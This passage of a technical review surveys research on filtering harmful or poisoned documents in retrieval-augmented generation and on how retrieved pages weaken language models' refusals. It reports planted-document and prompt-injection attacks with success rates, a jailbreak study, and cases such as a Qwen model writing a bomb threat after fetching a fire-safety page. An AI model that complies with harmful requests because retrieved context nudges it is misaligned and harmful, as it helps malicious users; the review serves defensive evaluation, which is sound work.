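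The averaged run, though, has a fifth of the other top run's harmful score and a helpful score about 11% lower. The main measure weights harm and help equally, but an operator who thinks a page of false medical advice does more damage than a correct page does good would find the averaged run much better.

The method also worked on the open web. NIST lists a helpful score of 0.254 and a harmful score of 0.031 for the 2021 run "vera0", which again used the correct answers. The difference of 0.222 is about five times the best automatic result that Zhang and colleagues list for that year. But the automatic runs didn't use the correct answers, so the comparison can't show how much label prediction contributed.

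### When the system has to find the answer

A real search engine has no organiser to supply the answer, and in 2022 the track withheld it. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, tried several ways of predicting it. If the predicted answer is yes, the final score of a page is

$$w\,s + (1-w)(t-f)$$

where $s$ is the relevance score, $t$ and $f$ are the probabilities of "true" and "false", and $w$ is the weight of relevance. If the answer is no, $t$ and $f$ change places. Dividing by $w$ turns this into relevance minus a harm penalty, with $f-t$ as the harm score and $\lambda = (1-w)/w$. Pradeep and Lin used $w = 0.95$, so their $\lambda$ was only about 0.05.

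| Ranking, 2022 | Source of the answers | Answers correct | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5, original question | None | | 0.284 | 0.194 |
| monoT5, reworded question | GPT-3 | 86% | 0.328 | 0.126 |
| Label prediction alone | GPT-3 | 86% | 0.284 | 0.097 |
| Combined score | GPT-3 | 86% | 0.339 | 0.117 |
| Combined score | GPT-3 and Vera | 88% | 0.346 | 0.089 |
| Combined score | GPT-4 | 94% | 0.353 | 0.089 |
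| Combined score | Correct answers | 100% | 0.360 | 0.080 |

Label prediction was less effective with predicted answers. Used alone, it cut the harmful score by 23% compared with monoT5 on the same reworded questions, but it also lowered the helpful score by 13%.

A wrong answer does more damage than a noisy harm score because it reverses the score's sign. If the system's answer is that ice is good for burns, it promotes pages that recommend ice and demotes pages that warn against it. Seven of GPT-3's 50 answers were wrong, and using its answers made the harmful score 47% higher than using the correct ones. Adding Vera's predictions to GPT-3's corrected only one answer on balance but lowered the harmful score by 24%, so some questions affect the harmful score far more than others.

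Vera can also predict answers without GPT-3, by averaging its labels over the 50 most relevant pages. This was the weakest method Pradeep and Lin tried. NIST records an accuracy of 68% and a false-positive rate of 48%, so Vera misclassified nearly half of the unhelpful treatments as helpful. The method is in effect a vote among web pages, so it is most likely to fail on questions where misinformation is most common. Zhang and colleagues also used a majority vote in their 2021 system.

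GPT-4 answered from its own knowledge, without any documents. Such a model could answer the user's yes-or-no question directly, and search would then mainly provide evidence and detail. The model would lack the knowledge to answer questions newer than its training data, such as those about COVID-19 in early 2020.

### How many candidates to rerank

*University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) tested two harm scores separately. The misinformation score compares a page's stance with the supplied answer, much as Vera does, but with a model trained on general news. The credibility score does not depend on the question and uses features such as a site's popularity, its readability and the number of style definitions in its code, a rough sign of the effort put into its design.

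| Ranking | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.407 | 0.145 |
| Misinformation score, top 100 | 0.374 | 0.126 |
| Misinformation score, top 200 | 0.387 | 0.109 |
| Credibility score, top 100 | 0.347 | 0.089 |
| Credibility score, top 200 | 0.339 | 0.083 |

Reranking 200 candidates instead of 100 lowered the harmful score with both methods, because a larger pool gives the reranker more harmless pages to put in place of harmful ones. The helpful results also improved with the misinformation score but got slightly worse with the credibility score, probably because the deeper candidates included credible pages that had little to do with the question.

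This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' warning that deep reranking can move harmful pages up the ranking. A larger pool contains more harmless replacements, but also more harmful pages that the classifier might mistake for good ones, and a weak classifier applied to 10,000 pages has many chances to make that mistake. Copenhagen's test stopped at 200 pages, so it doesn't show at what pool size the benefit ends.

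All 13 Copenhagen runs had a worse harmful score than the track's median of 0.075. Combining relevance, credibility and misinformation in one score brought the helpful score back to about 0.41 in the best cases, but the harmful score stayed close to its level without reranking. Possible reasons are that relevance had equal or greater weight and that the stance model was trained on the wrong kind of text.

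Their method of combining scores has a further drawback for malicious requests. They rescaled each score by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation. Harm scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Rescaling works for ranking, but a cut-off has to use the original scores to catch a list in which every result is dangerous.

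A low harmful score by itself proves little, because a run can have one while returning almost nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that, among the leading automatic runs of 2021, the run with the lowest harmful score (0.022) had a helpful score of 0.006.

### Reranking tools for agents

An agent's tools are programs it can call, for instance to look up a price or delete a file. When there are thousands of tools, a retriever selects a few for each request, and a poor selection can enable the agent to take a dangerous action. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, apply the harm-penalised score to this problem. Every tool has a risk level from 1 (reads harmless data) to 5 (could cause large-scale damage), which a small neural network predicts from the tool's description. A second small network predicts relevance from the embeddings of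 the request and the tool.

The main test used 1,000 requests and 2,032 tools. "Exposure" below is the share of the top five places that went to tools with a risk of 3 or more. Ranking quality is NDCG@5, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top.

| λ | Exposure | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.558 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.526 |

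Going from 0 to 0.2 cut exposure by 47% and ranking quality by 6%. Before any reranking, exposure was 0.176 and quality was 0.429, so training for relevance alone (the first row) greatly improved the ranking but slightly increased exposure to harmful material.

The trade-off looks less favourable for requests that need a risky tool. At $\lambda = 0$, 66% of them had a suitable risky tool in the top five, compared with 51% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding score-sharing between related tools and a rule that normally allows only one risky tool in the top five lowered the figure to 40%. A penalty that ignores the request lowers the score of a file-deletion tool even when the user has asked the agent to delete a file.

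Exposure started at only 0.026 for requests that needed no risky tool, so more than four-fifths of all exposure, and most of the reduction, came from requests that did need one. Some of the removed tools were unnecessary, but the falling success rate shows that others were ones the user wanted. Li and colleagues call this the expected drawback of conservative filtering and leave the setting to the operator.

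Another test used 30 requests built so that the right tool was safe but surrounded by similar risky ones. The full system with the rule cut exposure from 0.393 to 0.111, but ranking quality fell from 0.658 to 0.478. That drop is much larger than in the main test, and closer to what we would expect from a harm filter for documents on a dangerous topic.

If too few tools satisfy the rule, the system fills the remaining places with the rejected ones in their original order. The tests never triggered this fallback, but if every candidate were risky, it would give the agent a full list of risky tools. An agent can work with three tools as well as with five, so leaving the places empty seems safer.

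The risk labels are a weak point. Three language models assigned them, and the researchers settled the models' larger disagreements. When a human expert independently labelled 150 tools, the labels matched exactly for 60% and came within one level for 77%. The larger differences mostly concerned vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as riskier. Because the researchers used the same labels to train the penalty and measure exposure, a tool labelled too low is neither penalised nor counted as exposure.

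### Trusting the source

Scoring harm by where a document was published takes less compute. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40 and AI-generated pages 0.30. The system fetches 15 candidates, reweights them and keeps five.

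The test collection had 120 health documents, including ten false ones written to match the questions. Across the top five results for ten questions, false documents took 16 of the 50 places without the weights (0.32) and 14 with them (0.28). Their share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, so the weights improved relevance much more than safety, at least in a collection this small.

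This result is disappointing because the test favoured the method, as all of the false documents carried the low-weight labels "user-generated" or "AI-generated". Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the rate rose for two questions because the weights also pushed down honest documents from low-rated sources. For instance, a false user post can overtake an honest AI-generated page that was slightly more similar to the question. Like subtraction, multiplication also can't change the order of candidates that all come from the same type of source.

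An attacker can do better by faking the label. A false post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36 as a user post but 0.855 as a peer-reviewed paper, which would put it at or near the top. In the researchers' comparison, documents with faked labels were harder to suppress. An operator can defend against this better by assigning labels from a list of known publishers than by accepting the label in a document's metadata. But even a genuine label describes only the publisher, so it can't show that a government page is outdated or that a patient's blog is right about burns.

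### Planted documents

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking to find documents planted by an attacker. An attacker who wants a false answer often adds several documents aimed at the same question. Each has to be close to the question to rank well, so they end up close to one another too.

BiRD first ranks 20 documents for the question. It then uses each of these documents as a query and compares the new ranking with the original. For a planted document the two tend to be alike, because the other planted documents come out on top both times. Write $s$ for the document's similarity to the question and $c$ for the correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1. The suspicion score is

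$$\frac{s}{1-c}$$

and BiRD removes documents that score above 2.5. With $s = 0.8$, a document with a correlation of 0.8 scores 4 and goes, while one with a correlation of 0.2 scores 1 and stays.

In one test on Natural Questions, with a Qwen model as the generator, an attack with five planted documents per question succeeded 87% of the time without a defence and 8% with BiRD. Accuracy under attack rose from 37% to 75%. Without an attack, BiRD lowered accuracy from 76% to 61%, a loss that an operator would see in normal use. It also added an average delay of 0.9 seconds. BiRD made almost no difference in this set-up against prompt injection, where the planted text carries instructions for the model. Those attacks succeeded 20% of the time without BiRD and 22% with it.

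None of this detects harm. A single page that sincerely but wrongly recommends ice for burns would probably pass, because no similar pages were planted with it. Five hospital sites that publish the same correct leaflet may look like a coordinated attack. The formula also treats a document as more suspicious the more similar it is to the question. At a correlation of 0.65, a document with a similarity of 0.9 scores 2.57 and is removed, while one with a similarity of 0.6 scores 1.71 and is kept, so the filter can remove the best answer first.

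### The only page that answers

An error in one page's harm score also affects the ranking of other pages. Suppose the classifier gives B in the earlier example a harm score of 0.9 instead of 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, B's score drops to 0.45, and the order becomes C, D, A, B. A system that keeps three documents now drops B, a good page, and keeps A, a harmful page it would otherwise have dropped.

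The loss is worse when no other page answers the question. The toxicologist might ask how to adjust an antidote's dose after exposure to a nerve agent. One page answers this, with a relevance of 0.95, but it also describes the agent in detail and has a harm score of 0.85. The next page is a general introduction with a relevance of 0.3 and a harm score of 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the useful page scores 0.525 and stays first. A harm limit of 0.8 removes it, and the toxicologist gets the introduction.

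A small penalty without a limit therefore leaves the only useful page ranked above its competitors, but it does the same for the only page of bomb-making instructions, which also beats its competitors by a wide margin. No choice of $\lambda$ or limit can separate the two cases while their scores are the same, so the harm score has to be lower for the toxicologist's question than for the bomb-maker's.

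Training a model to give such scores requires labels for pairs of questions and documents. Li and colleagues say their risk score ignores the request because they lacked such labels. Labelling each tool in their main test once takes 2,032 judgements, while labelling the top 100 candidates for each of the 1,000 requests would take 100,000. Vera could be trained on pairs because NIST's assessors had already judged pages against particular health questions. A comparable set for dual-use documents would have to pair the same page with both legitimate and malicious requests, such as the antidote page with questions from the toxicologist and the poisoner.

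## How retrieved documents change what the generator will answer

Removing a harmful document prevents an unsafe answer only if the answer depends on that document. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the generator might copy instructions from a retrieved manual. But the retriever might return a page about how police dispose of bombs, and the generator might write instructions from what it learned in training, even though it would have refused the same request without the page. A document filter can remove the manual, but the page about bomb disposal isn't harmful, so the filter would let it through. How much the filter helps depends on what share of unsafe answers get their content from the documents rather than from the model.

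### Documents that supply the content

A model that wasn't trained on a dangerous subject can only get its answers from the retrieved documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, including 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats, and their performance on general knowledge didn't suffer.

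The researchers then supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models performed well once the prompt included the abstract. The questions were easy by design, and these models lacked the instruction training in which chat models usually learn to refuse. The test therefore shows that a model can use dangerous information from its prompt that it did not learn in training, but a chat model might still refuse. Refusal training may not offer much protection, since Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 67% of malicious requests when BehnamGhader and colleagues put ten harmful passages and a jailbreak in its prompt.

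O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations. The resulting models resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. The protection failed when the researchers trained the models further on biothreat text and then supplied the abstract, but an attacker would have to be able to retrain the model to do this.

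Anyone who can search for dangerous text can also read it without a model, so retrieval may give an attacker little extra help. This argument is weaker when the text is hard to understand or sits in a private collection that the attacker can reach only through the model.

A model that depends on retrieved documents could be useful when a company runs it on its own servers. The company could train the model without dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate collection for trusted users. The model could then answer a toxicologist's question about nerve agents but not an anonymous user's. Filtering documents would control nearly all of the dangerous content in such a system. An ordinary model has usually learned some dangerous material in training and could still release it even if the documents were filtered.

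### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. They instructed the models to use only those paragraphs. Retrieval made most of the models considerably less safe. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

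The table divides the results for six of the models by whether at least one of the five paragraphs was unsafe.

| Model | Harmful rate, no documents | Harmful rate, safe documents | Harmful rate, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
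| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous than safe ones, but they were rare. Since 94.7% of the retrieved sets were safe, 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from safe sets. A perfect document filter that replaced every unsafe set with a safe one would have lowered the harmful rate only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the model then treated those questions like the others. Switching retrieval off would have lowered it to 0.3%.

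The labels probably make the documents look somewhat safer than they were, because a document counted as unsafe only if both judge models flagged it. If the judges missed half of the unsafe document sets, and those sets led to unsafe answers as often as the ones they caught, about 64% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers would still have come from truly safe sets.

The questions may also explain part of the gap between safe and unsafe documents. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects without retrieval. Some of the malware questions might have produced unsafe answers with any relevant document.

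An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put the document's own facts to a harmful use, as it did with the page about police GPS trackers and with a page on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, which it used to write a speech promoting denial. At other times the model added dangerous details that weren't in the documents. The 81.8% covers both patterns, so it overstates how often the model released its own knowledge. A filter that checks the request and the document together could in principle catch the GPS case, but inspecting documents can't reveal details that only the model has.

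One possible explanation is that models ignore the instruction to use only the documents. In a test of this, the models received harmless factual questions along with random paragraphs that didn't contain the answers. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of them correctly, so it was clearly using its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, yet its harmful rate had risen by almost nine points. Ignoring the instruction therefore can't explain Llama's result, unless relevant documents make it more likely to ignore the instruction than irrelevant ones do.

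An and colleagues suspect, roughly, that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse direct questions, so the model may treat a subject as acceptable when the prompt asks for a summary of several respectable paragraphs. Once it starts to answer, they suspect, it uses whatever it learned in training to be helpful. Retrieving even one document noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and retrieving more tended to make it worse.

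Retrieved documents can also make attacks less effective. The same study used two automated methods to find text that, when added to a harmful question, would make Llama-3-8B comply. The additions worked well without retrieval, but most failed once the prompt contained documents. Additions tuned on a fixed set of documents did better, but adding text to the question changed which documents the retriever found.

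### Falling refusals

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in models that could search Wikipedia or the web. They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest and the 250 harmful web-agent tasks in SafeArena. The figures below are averages over the five models, using the simpler of two web agents.

| Test set | Refusals, no search | Refusals, Wikipedia | Refusals, web | Safety score, no search | Safety score, Wikipedia |
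|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 4.91 | 4.53 |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 4.54 | 3.96 |

The safety score runs from 1 to 5 (safest). If every lost refusal on XSTest had become the worst possible answer, the score would have fallen by about 0.7 with Wikipedia. It fell by about 0.4, so some of the new answers must have been fairly harmless. A drop in refusals is a warning sign, but using it to measure the rise in harm gives an overestimate.

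In a further test with a small Llama model, a single document was enough to lower the refusal rate. Fetching ten documents in each of four rounds or using better search queries made little further difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline depends little on what the model retrieves.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Yu and colleagues measured search quality on a fact-checking dataset, where better queries raised recall from 16.8% to 49.7%, but they didn't measure how relevant the retrieved documents were to harmful requests. More importantly, giving a model a search tool changes its instructions as well as its context. The agent's prompt tells it to search and then answer, and that instruction may cause part of the decline independently of the documents, a possibility the paper mentions. Separating the two causes would require testing an agent that has the same instructions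 but receives irrelevant documents.

Access to Wikipedia lowered refusal rates at every size of Gemma, but less in larger models. The 1B version refused 24% of the SafeArena tasks with Wikipedia and 82% without it, a drop of 58 percentage points. The 27B version refused 70% with it and 91% without it, a drop of 21 points.

### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues chose which page each model would retrieve, so differences in how well the models search couldn't affect the results. For each of 320 harmful requests, they searched the web for up to five relevant pages with different stances. GPT-4 rated each page from 1, for one that opposes the request, to 5, for one that provides exactly what the request asks for. The researchers then instructed eight open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters to fetch a particular page and carry out the request based on its content.

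The table gives the eight models' average scores on GPT-4o's scale from 1 (full refusal) to 5:

| Page | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Discusses the subject without providing what was asked | 2.73 |
| Provides part of it | 2.71 |
| Provides most of it | 2.71 |
| Provides all of it | 2.91 |
| About another subject | 1.72 |

Pages that provided all the requested material raised the score by 1.11 points. Pages that discussed the subject without providing that material raised it by 0.93 points, 84% as much. A filter that removed only the pages providing the material would therefore have made little difference to these models. Pages differ in length and authority as well as stance, so stance may not account for every difference in the table.

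The rise with opposing pages is the most surprising result and the least certain. It was statistically reliable for five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly. The published confidence intervals also suggest a smaller effect than the averages do. Their midpoints average about 0.26, compared with the 0.45 in the table, and for all four Qwen models the difference between the averages is above the interval's upper bound. This may be because the two averages cover different requests, since 39 of the 320 requests had no opposing page.

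Most closed models changed much less. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. The exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.61. When given no page, Claude refused every request and scored 1.00, so its score could have risen much more.

These figures leave out requests for copyrighted text. For those requests, opposing pages made four of the six closed models safer, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues exclude them because a page about copyright enforcement usually doesn't discuss the work the user wants. That is reasonable, but the averages for the open models include copyright requests, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

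The pages unrelated to the request covered malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some gave full instructions. Even so, the average score with these pages was slightly lower than with no page at all. Evidently, a dangerous page has to be about the subject of the request to make a model more willing to help with harm.

### Where the harmful details come from

A retrieved page that opposes a harmful request is unlikely to contain the harmful answer, so the model must add something. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat. After fetching a fire-safety page on how to respond to bomb threats, it wrote one in the first person, with a location and a deadline. The page contained no such threat. Writing one takes no special knowledge, so the model was already able to do it, and the page changed only its willingness.

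Nawal and colleagues looked for the source of the harmful details in two Qwen models' answers, using 100 requests for each model. Opposing pages made the answer more harmful for 26 requests with the 7B model and 28 with the 14B model. In these cases the pages scored about 2 on the harmfulness scale and the answers above 4. Around nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers didn't occur on the page, but a close paraphrase would also contain many new sequences, so this figure alone is weak evidence of where the details came from.

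A better test compared each model's answers with what it wrote when the researchers disabled its tendency to refuse and gave it no page. The answers were worded more like this unrestricted output than like the page in 11 of 14 cases for the 7B model and 10 of 11 for the 14B model. The samples are small, but they support the idea that the page led the model to give an answer it could already produce.

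The researchers then rewrote the opposing pages, replacing terms from the harmful subject with neutral ones but keeping the warnings. They measured the probability that the model's first word would be a typical start to a refusal, such as "Sorry".

| Content in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page without the subject's terms | 65% | 81% |
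| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

Removing the terms brought back most of the refusals, so the subject of the page seems to matter more than its warnings. The measure is crude, since an answer that opens with "The page" counts as compliance even if the model then refuses. But the original and rewritten pages were tested under the same conditions, and the difference in refusals is large.

This result is a problem for filters that judge documents by how harmful they look. A page of warnings is what a worried parent should receive, so it would be wrong to remove it to protect the generator. But leaving it in the prompt may make a weaker model more likely to comply with a malicious request on the same subject.

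### When the answer is missing from the documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* reports more reassuring results. It tests five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers are at least partly available on Wikipedia. There are four conditions: the prompt contains no documents, a document with the answer, related documents without the answer, or random harmless documents. For a question about making a bomb that can defeat armoured police vehicles, one related document is an article on blast walls.

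An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three guard models flagged it. All five models had their highest rate of harmful answers when the retrieved documents contained the answer. Related documents without the answer clearly raised the rate only for Qwen2.5-7B. They raised it slightly for Phi-4, and for Gemma, Llama and Ministral it stayed near or fell below the level without documents.

The researchers also checked how often the answers contained the specific information requested. This measures accuracy, so it includes answers the judges didn't consider harmful.

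| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that contained the answer raised average accuracy from 17% to 66%. For these questions and models, a filter that removed such documents would therefore prevent many harmful answers.

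In Qwen's row, related documents clearly raised the share of answers judged harmful but hardly raised the share that contained the requested information. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent from a container, Qwen refused if it had no documents. Given related documents about a mortar, it said they didn't contain the details, then listed general considerations, such as using a container that can withstand the impact. A safety judge should mark that answer as harmful, but it is far less useful to an attacker than the real procedure.

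Random documents produced the lowest harmful rates, partly because the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents, and many replied that the documents didn't contain the information. For example, Phi-4 was asked how a particular text describes causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it refused because the subject was harmful and suggested where to find support. With random documents, it replied that they were about gardening. The second kind of reply is safe only as long as the search doesn't return relevant documents.

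If a filter removes every relevant page and the retriever replaces them with irrelevant ones, the rate of harmful answers will drop sharply, and the generator will appear more careful to an operator evaluating the filter. But a toxicologist who asks about an antidote will also get the answer that the documents contain nothing about it. Gemma-7B's apparent safety in the tests by An and colleagues had a similar cause.

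In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, models with higher accuracy on harmless questions tended to have lower accuracy on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can read documents well and still decline to pass on a harmful answer they contain.

### Why the studies disagree

The results of Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page often weakens a model's refusals even when it doesn't contain the answer, while *RAG-Safety-Bench* suggests that such pages usually don't. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with similar results. Pages without the answer made Qwen clearly less safe, but the opposing pages in one study and the related documents in the other had no clear effect on Llama or Gemma.

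Half of the open models that Nawal and colleagues tested are Qwen models. Opposing pages raised the Qwen models' scores by about 0.7 on average and the other four models' scores by about 0.2, so a different selection would have produced a much smaller headline figure. The two studies don't fully agree, though. Pages that discussed the subject without opposing the request raised the scores of Llama and Gemma by about 0.4.

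The type of request probably explains some of the remaining difference. *RAG-Safety-Bench* asks factual questions, so a model that follows the instruction to use only the documents cannot answer when they lack the fact. Nawal and colleagues' requests include tasks such as writing a threat or disinformation, and a page on the subject gives the model enough to start from. Their prompt also tells the model to fetch the page and carry out the request, which may encourage compliance. When they pasted the page into the prompt instead, the average score across all stances fell from 2.66 to 2.47. Fetching the page before the harmful request arrived had a similar effect.

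The instruction to use only the documents can't be the whole explanation. An and colleagues also used it and found large increases, but their results hardly changed when they let the models use their own knowledge as well. Their safe documents, however, may have contained parts of an answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used GPT-4.1-mini to confirm that none of its related documents contained the information needed to answer the question directly.

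The judges also differ. On the five-point scale, a model that moves from a firm refusal to vague general information raises the average score, but a guard model that only labels answers safe or unsafe may give both the same label. Guard models also disagree with one another. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

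All four studies that tested refusal used models from 2025 or earlier, and their results vary widely by model, so an operator can't assume that a new generator will behave like Qwen or like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The operator can test this fairly easily by giving the generator harmful requests together with relevant documents that don't contain the answers. If the generator stays as safe as it is without documents, removing harmful documents should prevent most of the damage that retrieval does. If it becomes less safe, the operator also needs a safeguard that acts on the generator or its answers, because a document filter won't remove harmless documents.

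## Filtering while the context is assembled

After the passages are ranked and before the model writes its answer, a program decides which passages go into the prompt and in what form. It has the request and all the chosen passages, so a filter here can catch a dangerous procedure that chunking has split into two harmless-looking halves. The program also controls things unrelated to how harmful a passage is, such as how many passages the model gets and when. These choices affect the harmless pages on dangerous subjects that a document filter leaves in.

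### How many passages to include

Each extra passage raises the chance that a harmful one gets through. If 5% of the passages that reach this stage are harmful, independently of one another, a prompt with five passages has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a prompt with twenty has a 64% chance. A shorter prompt therefore reduces exposure to false advice and planted instructions. It is less effective when the user asks for dangerous help, since An and colleagues found that even one document changed the models' behaviour.

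Irrelevant passages also lower accuracy. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding one distracting passage lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that combine facts from two passages. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that distracting passages can make an answer worse even when the relevant passages come first, so better ranking alone doesn't solve the problem.

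Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave models twenty passages and varied how many were inappropriate, meaning fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. One fake news item among twenty passages cut the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%. To explain why so little bad material does so much damage, they borrow a model of animal learning. If $V$ is the current influence of one kind of passage on the answer, from 0 to 1, another passage of that kind adds

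$$\Delta V = c\,(1-V)$$

With $c = 0.2$, the first bad passage raises the influence of bad material from 0 to 0.2, the second to 0.36 and the third to 0.49, so each adds less than the one before. The paper's derivation of $c$ mistakenly divides by a factor instead of multiplying by it, but the curve has the same general shape either way.

### Dropping passages

The same study tested a simple filter, in which the model labels each passage and the system deletes those labelled inappropriate. The scores below are for a Qwen2 model and average two ratings out of 100, one for agreement with a reference answer and one for absence of inappropriate content. For the last column, the researchers trained the model to judge the passages and then answer, with all the passages still in the prompt.

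| Inappropriate passages out of 20 | No filter | Filter | Trained to judge, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 64.7 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

The filter recovered about 89% of the lost quality when there was one bad passage and about a third when there were ten. This is likely because a filter that misses one bad passage in five will usually catch a single one but leave about two out of ten, and one or two are enough to cause most of the quality loss. Filtering at this stage therefore works best when earlier stages have removed most of the bad material.

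GPT-4o gave these ratings, and it may exaggerate the harm. In a sample of answers from a Gemma model, mixed passages lowered cleanliness by 16 points according to human raters and by 33.5 points according to GPT-4o.

### Cutting and summarising

The system can remove only the harmful part of a passage instead of dropping the whole passage. A spam detector, for example, still needs the rest of an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's messages. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes SONAR, which deletes sentences that look like planted instructions and rejoins the rest in their original order. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested similar cleaning against 17 kinds of planted instruction. Models followed the instructions less often and most of the legitimate text survived, though some attacks still worked.

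This approach suits planted instructions because they have little to do with the rest of the page. False advice is harder to cut out, because deleting the sentence that states a myth can leave the warning after it with nothing to refer to, just as a badly placed chunk boundary can. Dangerous help is harder still, since the same sentences on a toxicology page may be both useful and harmful.

A summary can leave out dangerous detail, but it can also leave out a warning or add a mistake. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, cites studies of how often generated text contains unsupported content. The rate was 1% or 2% in controlled note-writing, while at the high end 42% of summaries contained at least one unsupported statement. Its method shows clinicians important source sentences that are probably missing from the summary. A RAG system could run a similar check before discarding the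 original page, but it would have no clinician to read the results. Summaries also keep the page's subject, which may be why summarising undid only part of the harm that retrieval caused in Nawal and colleagues' tests.

### When and how the page arrives

Nawal and colleagues also varied how a page reached the model without changing its text. The scores are averages for eight open models, on the scale from 1 (full refusal) to 5.

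| Delivery | Order of events | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The model receives only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Fetched for the request | The user sends a link and the harmful request, the model fetches the page, then it answers | 2.66 |
| Pasted into the prompt | The model receives the page's text followed by the request | 2.47 |
| Fetched in an earlier turn | The user asks only for the page, and makes the harmful request after the model has fetched it | 2.44 |

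Fetching the page in an earlier turn lowered the score by 0.22 points, about a quarter of the increase that retrieval had caused. About 46% of answers scored 3 or more when the model fetched the page for the request, compared with 38% for each of the other two methods.

Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to a commitment effect. They suggest that a model that fetches a page in response to a harmful request is less likely to refuse afterwards because it has already started to carry out the request. A model that fetched the page before the request arrived has not yet started on anything harmful.

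Several controls tested for other explanations. Three of them used six models and pages that contained everything requested. In this set-up, moving the fetch to an earlier turn lowered the score by 0.29.

- An extra turn might simply give the model another chance to refuse. The researchers put a greeting before the harmful request but still had the model fetch the page for that request. This lowered the score by only 0.10.
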